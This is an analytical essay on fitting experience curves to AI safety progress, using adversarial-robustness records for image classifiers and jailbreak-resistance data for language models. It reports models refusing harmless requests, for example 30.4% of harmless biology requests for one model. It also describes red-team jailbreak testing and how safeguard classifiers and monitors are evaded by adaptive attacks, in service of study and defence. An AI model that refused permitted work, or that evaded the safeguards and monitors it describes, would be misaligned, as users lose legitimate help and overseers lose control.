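As the battery record showed, the two rules coincide when experience grows at a steady rate g, with a yearly fall of b × g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues showed how closely real records match it. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate an annual fall in log price of 0.1209 from the experience curve and 0.1213 directly from the time trend. No statistical test could distinguish between the two rules using solar's record.

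Uneven output helps, but adding up the output smooths most of the unevenness away. Lafond and colleagues calculate that if output grows at an average log rate g with random swings of size s, growth in cumulative output swings by only about s × √tanh(g/2). Suppose annual alignment research grew 21% a year on average, but erratic funding made that rate swing by 20 percentage points either way. Growth in the cumulative total would vary by only about six points.

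The two rules can be separated only if effort doesn't simply rise steadily with time. If work on the invented safeguard stopped for three years, Wright's law predicts that the failure rate would stay at 15%, while the time trend predicts that it would fall to about 8%. Given the noise in the record, that gap is a little over two standard errors of the trend's forecast. This is only suggestive, so an analyst would want to see it in several methods at once. If effort instead tripled in a year, the test would be whether failures fell faster than before. It also helps to compare methods that grew at different speeds over the same years.

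The shock has to have a cause unrelated to the method's progress, though, such as a donor going bankrupt or a company closing a team for business reasons. A funder dropping a method because it had stopped working would not count, since the lack of progress would have caused the pause.

### A wartime experiment

The Second World War was the right kind of shock. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then orders levelled off and fell. The armed forces bought what the battlefield required, and a War Department review board noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Low costs therefore did little to drive demand, and production was far from a smooth exponential.

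Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected three sets of wartime records, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified munitions handbook. Production of one of Ford's armoured cars began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car still kept falling, roughly in proportion as the total built rose, which was the pattern the researchers were looking for.

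They then estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table converts their coefficients into learning rates.

| Records | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs: 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

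Experience and time mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. An analyst who ignored time would have got the labour figures about right but overstated the effect of experience on unit costs and contract prices by more than half.

The labour records are the strongest of the three datasets. The cost data cover only two dates per product. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch gets its own time trend, but the new estimate is so uncertain that the original could still be right. The results also depend on how much the country had produced before the war, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had to estimate. They think time's share could be as high as about 70%, but not higher without implausible assumptions. They also had no monthly data on research spending, which grew fast during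 the war, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may be due to research.

The results from their larger collection also differ from Mishina's study of the B-17, in which productivity stopped improving once production wound down. The wartime evidence supports the idea that increasing effort can lower costs, but products varied a lot, so one has to look at a particular product's own history first. The evidence also comes mostly from factories making fixed designs in huge numbers, which isn't much like alignment research.

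### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus thinks that experience curves are dangerous for policy because the learning rates are usually too high. The argument in Nordhaus (2011), *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, takes only a few lines. Suppose that experience grows at rate g and has a true exponent b. Suppose also that cost falls at a further rate h for reasons that have nothing to do with the product's own experience, such as better materials from another industry. The total rate of fall is then bg + h. An analyst who plots cost against experience divides this by g and gets

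b + h/g

The fitted exponent is right only if h is zero. If h is positive, the fitted exponent is too high, and the error is largest where experience grows slowly.

In Lafond and colleagues' data, for example, the cost measure for milk fell about 2% a year for 78 years while cumulative production grew only 0.7% a year. The fitted learning rate is 83% per doubling, more than three times solar's. Cumulative production didn't even double in that time, and it would be odd to think that the experience gained from a doubling would by itself cut the cost of milk by five-sixths.

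Nordhaus adds that falling prices also raise demand. In one numerical example with no learning, demand would grow 4% a year at constant prices, each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales, and progress unrelated to experience cuts costs by 1% a year. Output therefore grows 5% a year, and the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13% even though the true rate is zero. If the true exponent is 0.25 and the other assumptions stay the same, the fitted exponent is 0.4.

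Adding a time trend to the equation, which should correct this problem, makes it worse when the data are smooth. When Nordhaus estimated the learning exponent for American business productivity from 1948 to 2007, he got 0.28 without the trend and 2.15 with it. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a trend were essentially uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009. The wartime estimates were much more stable when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer added a trend, because war production had been so uneven.

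### Better base models as the outside improvement

In alignment, h is mostly the improvement in base models, which can reduce failures without any safety research. Suppose a method has a true learning rate of 20%, cumulative effort grows 21% a year, and better base models cut failures by 10% a year on their own. The fitted exponent is then 0.32 + 0.55 = 0.87, which gives an apparent learning rate of 45%.

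This mistake does no harm as long as everything continues as before. The fitted curve predicts that failures will fall 15% a year, and they do. The mistake matters when someone uses the curve to decide on funding. If funders raise the growth of cumulative effort from 21% to 42% a year, the curve predicts that failures will fall 26% a year, but they fall only 20%. If growth in effort slows to 5% a year, the curve predicts a fall of 4% a year, but failures still fall 11% because the base models keep improving. The curve therefore overstates both the benefit of extra funding and the harm from cuts.

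Outside changes can also increase failures. If attackers' tools improve enough that failures would rise 10% a year without new safety work, h is negative and the fitted exponent in this example drops to −0.18. Each doubling of safety research would then seem to increase failures by 13%, even though the research was reducing them.

Unlike energy economists, alignment researchers can often measure h directly. They can apply a safeguard from 2021, unchanged, to each later year's base model, attack every version with the same budget, and measure how fast failures fall. That rate is h for this safeguard, and they can subtract it before fitting the curve. Also testing new methods on one old model would check whether the effects of newer base models and newer methods add up.

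### Why forecasters still use the curves

Users of Wright's law know these objections. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used it to forecast the cost of solar power, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment. They treat experience as a proxy for factors that lower costs but are much harder to measure, such as effort and research, and don't claim that experience itself causes costs to fall. They prefer Wright's law to the time trend because it fits the intuition that trying harder achieves more, and they report that their main conclusions hold when they rerun everything with the time trend. They argue that nobody has properly tested models with more factors and that such models tend to overfit.

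Their other defence is the record of about 6,000 hindcasts, in which the errors were as large as the method predicted. This is a good reason to trust the method for solar panels. Alignment has no such record yet, so an analyst who applies the method to alignment is relying on evidence from chemicals and computer hardware.

The wartime study is a more direct answer to Nordhaus, because it shows that experience still has an effect when the data can separate it from time. But it also supports his point that ordinary fits attribute too much to experience. When a method's funding grows steadily, an experience curve and a time trend forecast about equally well, and the time trend is simpler because it doesn't require a count of effort. Deciding whether to spend more, however, requires knowing b, which an ordinary fit to a smooth record will not give.

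### Checking a fitted curve

Way and colleagues point out that energy modellers often assumed a floor under the price of solar power, and that prices repeatedly fell below it. They know of no evidence for such floors and don't use them. Safety tests do have floors, but the analyst should measure them rather than guess.

| Failure | Signs of it |
|---|---|
| Too few doublings | Cumulative effort has doubled only once or twice. Leaving out one year's change moves the learning rate a lot (in the invented record, to anywhere from 36% to 48%). |
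| A changed test | Failures jump or drop in the year that researchers switched the benchmark, the grader or the attack. An old method scores differently on the new version. |
| An ignored floor | The fall per doubling keeps shrinking, and recent results all lie above the line. On inspection, many of the remaining "failures" are labelling mistakes. |
| Only successful methods included | Every method in the data is still in use, and nobody can say how many others researchers tried and dropped. |
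| Reverse causation | Effort rises after good results and not before them, for example when papers on a method multiply the year after it first works. |

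## Robust image classifiers

Robust image classification has the longest record of comparable results of any AI safety method. Researchers have tested nearly a hundred defended models published since 2018 with the same attack on the same photographs. The record has most of the faults that can distort an experience curve, but it is long enough to see how much each fault changes the learning rate.

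### The CIFAR-10 test

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are stored as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, or 8/255 of the full range. Changes this small are usually hard to see, but on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, they reduce the accuracy of a classifier with no defence from 94.78% to 0.0%.

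Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The remaining share is its robust error, the failure rate to plot on an experience curve.

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier while it is learning. It tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

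Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and θ is the classifier's adjustable weights. δ is the attacker's change to the image, limited to 8/255 per number, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. In the inner part, the attacker works out which way to nudge each number to raise the loss, takes a small step, cuts back any change over the limit, and repeats this about ten times. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. The attack makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

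Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so a test shows only that one particular attack failed, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, the standard evaluation, therefore combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) built its leaderboard around AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that behave randomly, run an optimisation loop on each image or give attackers no useful gradients (the calculations that show which way to change a pixel). These features usually obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust. The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if somebody has found a stronger attack. It was standard enough for forecasters to make numerical predictions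 about it in 2021.

This test is narrow, though. Croce and colleagues also tried four classifiers on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The undefended classifier got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 39%.

### The record from 2018 to 2026

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack |
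| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A much larger network, plus extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% | No improvement |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |
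| 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% | A different type of network, trained for longer |
| 2026 | 74.97% | 95.76% | No improvement found |

The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench. The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), which used AutoAttack but is not on the leaderboard. All 98 defended models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Researchers still use AutoAttack, but often with smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tries add-on defences on a network that starts at about 48%.

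Robust error fell from 56% to 25% in seven years, an average of 11% a year. The yearly changes are so uneven that the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 20%.

A single curve would also combine gains from several sources. WideResNet-34-10, the network behind the 2018 result, allows a cleaner comparison because many later teams trained it only on CIFAR-10's own photographs. Its best robust accuracy was 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% by 2022, and nobody on the leaderboard has beaten that since. This improvement accounts for a little over a third of the total fall in error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came with more images and bigger or different networks.

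The synthetic images illustrate Nordhaus's objection, because they come from diffusion models, which other researchers developed to make pictures, not to defend classifiers. They also make progress in 2021 hard to summarize. Among teams that used no extra real photographs, the best result rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 64.58% in March 2021 with 1 million synthetic images, and then to 66.10% later that year with 100 million, while the overall record rose by less than a point.

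Accuracy under attack depends partly on ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that mislabels the original photograph also fails under attack. The attack lowered the 2024 model's accuracy by 19.97 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%, and the 2025 model's by 20.79 points. Because the 2025 model lost slightly more to the attack, its record came entirely from better ordinary accuracy.

Making a classifier robust now sacrifices less accuracy on unattacked photographs. The best defended model got 12.9% of them wrong in 2018 and 4.2% in 2025. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on unattacked photographs, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

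### Would more computing solve it?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find out why such a simple problem was still unsolved. They did 238 training runs with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and, for most of the runs, 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with quality scores (FID) ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and 0 is a perfect match.

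They then fitted a scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the loss on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E′, the irreducible loss. Both B′ and E′ depend on image quality. In particular,

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

so worse images raise the floor.

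The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. If a developer divides extra compute optimally between parameters and images, each doubling of compute removes only about 8% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 360 times as much compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line for converting loss into accuracy. Combining it with the formula for E′ puts the ceiling at about 90% with perfect synthetic images, 84% with their best generator and 76% with one whose FID is 6.79. (These figures are for a cheaper attack that gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack.)

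The law predicted results well for two generator settings left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record-holder, at 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount on a network less than a third of the size, trained it on more images, and got 71.59%. They then used about seven times as much computing to reach 73.71%. Of the three-point gain, 0.9 points came from making better choices with the same amount of computing, and 2.1 came from using more. Only the 0.9 points are progress in method, but a record that lists only the winning model each year can't separate them from the gain due to scaling.

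Further scaling looks hopeless. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That would occupy 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time for 3,000 years, and is about 700 million times the computing used in the record run.

An extrapolation that long shouldn't be taken literally, and the plateau partly depends on the choice of formula. The paper's simplest fit has no floor and predicts a loss of 0.50 for one generator's images at 10²⁵ operations, while the formula above has a floor of 0.56 for the same images. A third formula puts the ceiling with perfect images at about 87%.

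### The human study

To find out whether the plateau was real, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled both the attacked images and the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones.

The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

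This is because some attacks change what the picture shows. The study counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the judges made the same mistake as the model, because the altered photograph looked like, say, a dog instead of a horse. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

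This is good evidence that error on the test has a floor, but not of the floor's exact height. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the model, not people, so the 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do if someone attacked them directly. The floor would be 7.3 points based on the invalid images alone, 9.5 based on the human errors, and, based on the scaling law, 10 with perfect images or 16 with the best ones available.

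The 2025 record is consistent with all of these limits. Judging by the published model sizes and training times, Wu and colleagues used roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, about 40% more than Bartoldson and colleagues, to gain 1.26 points. Their smaller network was more promising, reaching 71.31% with a little over half the computing used for the earlier 70.69% model. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their law only to WideResNets, so better designs could reach the plateau with less computing, or perhaps move it.

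### Fitting the curve with a floor

The best robust accuracy rose from 66.56% at the end of 2022 to 73.71% in 2024. Robust error fell from 33.44 points to 26.29, a 21% reduction. If 10 points of error are irreducible, the reducible part fell from 23.44 to 16.29, a 31% reduction. If 16 points are irreducible, it fell from 17.44 to 10.29, a 41% reduction.

How fast error fell depends on the start date. The 66.56% model came out in March 2021, and no other model beat it for two years. Error fell about 15% a year counting from the end of 2022, but only 7% a year counting from the model's release.

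The number of papers is the easiest measure of effort to find. Carlini (2018), a reading list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples when he last updated it in November 2019. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 in about 2021. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found just over 10,000. A list that Carlini kept until September 2025 had 13,697 by then, and a continuation by Waseda University (2026) had added 2,806 by September 2026.

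Robust error plotted against the cumulative number of papers is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Error fell 11% with each doubling of the number of papers between 2019 and 2021, and 12% with each doubling between 2021 and 2025. The lowest error has not improved over the latest 2,806 papers.

That regularity rests on only three points, which can easily line up by chance, and most of these papers have nothing to do with defending CIFAR-10 classifiers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that only 1,652 of their 10,000 papers might be about defences. The newer papers include many attacks on language models and robots. If work on image defences has grown more slowly than the whole list, the true learning rate per doubling of relevant papers is higher.

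The next table shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. The second row assumes, perhaps wrongly, that effort on robustness grew 21% a year, as the safety field's headcount did. The third row uses the amount of computing in each record-setting training run, and starts from the 70.69% model of 2023 because the computing used in earlier runs is harder to estimate.

| Measure of effort | Growth in effort | Learning rate, no floor | Floor of 10 points | Floor of 16 points |
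|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2021–2024 | 3.3 times | 13% | 19% | 26% |
| Researcher-years, 2021–2024 | 1.9 times | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Computing per record run, 2023–2024 | 6.9 times | 4% | 6% | 9% |

One could therefore report that robustness improves as fast as solar power, nearly twice as fast, or hardly at all. The computing row isn't really an experience curve, though, because it shows scaling.

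The higher learning rate implies slower progress here because it is paired with an error floor. Halving robust error from its 2025 level of 25 points would take about five more doublings of papers with a 13% learning rate and no floor, but between eight and nine with a 19% learning rate and a floor of 10 points. Getting the error down to 5 points would take about 12 doublings in the first case and is impossible in the second.

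The record doesn't show which floor is right. The three paper-based curves, fitted to data from 2021 and 2024, predict a robust error of 24.7, 24.8 and 25.0 points by September 2025. The actual figure was 25.0, which slightly favours the highest floor, but the gaps between the predictions are far smaller than the usual yearly variation. The human study gives better evidence about the floor than the curve does, because it examined the failures directly.

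### Defences that later failed

This analysis relies on figures that RobustBench has checked. Published claims would give a very different history, because many defences failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recalls testing the defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference this way with two colleagues and finding that the vast majority did nothing to improve robustness.

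Two years later, Carlini and three other researchers picked thirteen newer defences that looked interesting, expecting to find progress, but they broke all thirteen. Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that over thirty peer-reviewed defences later proved ineffective.

The thirteen defences mostly failed for the same reason as the earlier ones. They made gradients hard to use, so standard attacks failed to find harmful changes to the image that still existed. Their developers knew about this problem and argued at length that their defences didn't have it. All but three of the teams had tried an adaptive attack, but their attacks were too weak.

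Carlini thinks that good evaluations are hard, that conferences lack qualified reviewers, and that researchers have little reason to break their own work, since they can't publish a defence they have broken.

RobustBench includes some of these corrections in its entries. MeanSparse, from 2024, adds a filtering step to an already trained classifier. Added to the 73.71% model, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack that worked around the filter lowered the score to 73.10%, so the addition had made the classifier slightly worse. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still gives the uncorrected figure and calls the MeanSparse version the most robust model.

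An error like this at the end of the record makes the curve too steep. With 75.28% as the 2024 figure, the learning rate per doubling of papers rises from 13% to 16%. The problem is likely to recur, because researchers have had the least time to break the newest claims. Using the best claim from each year adds to the problem, since the highest score is more likely than most to be an overestimate.

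An overstated result in the middle of the record can make progress appear in the wrong year. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when attackers reused images designed to fool the classifier it was based on. With the uncorrected score, robust error falls 16% in 2021 and then does not change through 2023. With the corrected score, it falls 2% in 2021, does not change in 2022 and falls 13% in 2023. An analyst comparing the uncorrected figures with funding or paper counts could credit the wrong research.

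Ordinary adversarial training has held up much better. For the leading models of 2020 and 2021, stronger evaluations lowered the AutoAttack score by only a few hundredths of a point. A curve for this one method is therefore fairly trustworthy, but it leaves out the effort that went into failed defences. An estimate of progress per researcher-year should include that effort.

Retesting every old defence would give a fairer history, but it is difficult. Carlini, Rando and colleagues chose 211 varied defence papers with public code and could get the code running for only 46, mostly because the rest was out of date or poorly documented. They also had AI agents attack the working defences, and in early 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21% of them. Agents have become much more capable since then, so retesting may now be practical.

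## Language-model safeguards against jailbreaks

The CIFAR-10 test limits how far an attacker may alter each image, but an attacker can type anything into a language model, and someone has to judge whether the answer would help a person do harm. The most useful measure of progress is therefore the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, though this data exists for only a handful of models.

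### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading AI models, often with the companies that make them. Its safeguard testers pose as attackers and try to get models to give answers that break the company's rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

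Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. The two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The failure rate, measured only by whether an expert can break a model, has stayed at 100%, and the only improvement is in how long it takes the expert to do so.

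Two models are only weak evidence of a trend. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The 10 minutes covers finding and applying someone else's attack but not inventing it, while the 7 hours includes the inventing, so the real gap in difficulty could be much smaller than 40-fold. It could also be larger, since AISI's testers presumably improved between the two tests.

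The choice of models matters even more. Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, a 10-fold difference. Because gaps this large exist at a single point in time, an analyst comparing two models six months apart could find a large improvement, none, or a decline. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, AISI found much less progress, partly because users can remove the safeguards.

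AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late October 2026, but OpenAI has described some of AISI's later tests in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an AISI expert took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration mistake prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

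Three months later, AISI broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

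The first two results, 10 minutes and 7 hours, are for biology, while the later two, 6 hours and "hours", are for cyberattacks. The access differed too, so the apparent plateau after the initial jump doesn't show whether biological safeguards have kept improving.

### Too fast for an experience curve

At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated, the number of safety researchers rises by about 10% in six months. If cumulative effort grew at the same rate, it completed about a seventh of a doubling between AISI's two models. A 40-fold gain from that increase would mean that each full doubling multiplies the time to break a model by about 450 billion, which would turn ten minutes into more than eight million years.

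That is implausible, so the field's total effort must be the wrong thing to count. Effort on the particular safeguard may have grown much faster. Suppose an attacker's chance of success per hour falls by 20% with each doubling of work on that safeguard. A 40-fold reduction then takes 16.5 doublings, or about 95,000 times the original effort, which is still implausible. If the chance falls by 50% per doubling, the same reduction takes 40 times the effort. A company could manage that if it had barely started, for example by going from one person-year of work on biological safeguards to 40.

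The other explanation is that companies added new kinds of protection. AISI credits new safety training, additional real-time conversation monitors, and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Adding a layer can suddenly increase the effort a jailbreak takes. Suppose that one attempt in 20 gets past the model's own refusals, and that one in 20 of those gets past a separate monitor. An attacker then needs 20 attempts on average without the monitor and 400 with it. Improving the monitor over the following year might not produce a comparable gain. In practice, the gain from a new layer is smaller because layers tend to fail on some of the same inputs. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap.

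OpenAI's 2026 models follow this pattern. For GPT-5.6, the company strengthened the system around the model, and the model on its own resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked on the model itself. The company reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. The failure rate fell almost fivefold within a few months, from 41% to 8.5%, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. These are the company's own tests, but they show the model's resistance improving substantially only after OpenAI had put more work into it.

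### Effort or capability

Better base models could explain the gains, as they do for many safety benchmarks. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI models in a range of situations. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3).

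Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that this effect was tiny compared with a 40-fold change. Davies concludes that the big gains came from companies' targeted investment. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve too.

Gains in model capability are less likely to produce a false experience curve for jailbreak safeguards than for a test like TruthfulQA. The evidence that investment explains how long safeguards last is weaker than the evidence that capability doesn't. It relies on ruling out capability, the main alternative, and on knowing roughly which companies worked hardest. Nobody has published data comparing each company's spending with how long its safeguards lasted.

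*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows how much similar models can differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

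| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost of jailbreaking a model varies more than a hundredfold among models on sale in the same week. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and notes that other companies could copy methods that are already public.

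Newer models aren't automatically safer, either. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. An experience curve for the whole field would average companies that work hard on safeguards with companies that don't, so it wouldn't describe either group.

### Safeguard classifiers and their costs

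Safeguard classifiers are probably the clearest example of a new layer. These separate programs check the user's prompts, the model's answers, or both, and block anything they classify as dangerous.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to run. A later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through every level within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

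The computing and needless refusals that came with this protection then fell quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a light check on every conversation and a more demanding one only on suspicious conversations. This needed about a fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that gave every conversation the full check, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The computing and needless refusals required for a given level of protection might follow an experience curve better than protection itself does, because they are easy to measure. So far there are only two data points, and they don't use quite the same measures.

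Low refusal rates can also hide other drawbacks. Anthropic reports that when Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore does about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also hinder some legitimate users, who can retry on a weaker model. Its monitoring system still misses some cases, catching 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in a deliberately difficult set.

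The next table gives OpenAI's results for biology requests, using each model alone without the classifiers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | Needless refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as GPT-5.2, but it also refused twice as many harmless requests. Since then, unsafe answers have risen gradually and needless refusals have almost disappeared. A plot of unsafe answers alone would show progress reversing after GPT-5.4 and would leave out how much the models have improved for biologists doing ordinary work.

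### Strong results on fixed tests

GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on FAR.AI's tests, but AISI repeatedly broke its safeguards. The results are compatible because FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, while AISI's experts could adapt to everything they saw. Adaptive attacks are often more powerful and more expensive.

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83% of a set of cyber tasks using the best jailbreak found. That fell to 10% with the original safeguards, and to 0% after OpenAI studied the attack and added further protections. The 0% applies only to that attack, and AISI's experts found others, so a record containing only the last two figures would wrongly suggest complete success.

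*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks on 12 recent language-model defences, each tailored to the defence's design. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Image defences had failed in the same way for years. Errors this large in the reported rates would make a learning rate fitted to them meaningless.

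Rando, Zhang and colleagues take the argument further in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They argue that research on attacks has moved from toy problems, which it never solved, to problems that are worse in three respects:

- The goal is harder to define. An image classifier either names the right animal or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.
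- The problem is harder to solve, because an attacker can write almost anything and a defender can't list the possibilities in advance.
- Defences are harder to evaluate. Automated attacks on text often do worse than people, so a safeguard that survives them may still be weak.

They warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress.

People already disagree publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, while Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Until testers agree on a scale, two analysts could count different numbers of failures for the same model.

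The warning seems right about reliable protection, since nobody has yet shown a model that withstands determined experts. It is less convincing about the effort an attack takes, because seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But if the expert publishes the attack, the next person may need only ten minutes, as with AISI's first model, until the company fixes the weakness.

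### An opponent who also learns

A safeguard can get worse even if nobody changes it, because attackers learn new methods. Davies has seen this over two years of testing, with attackers developing more sophisticated methods each time the defenders made progress. Solar power doesn't have this problem. Sunlight doesn't adapt to better panels, so a manufacturer that finds a cheaper process can keep the gain.

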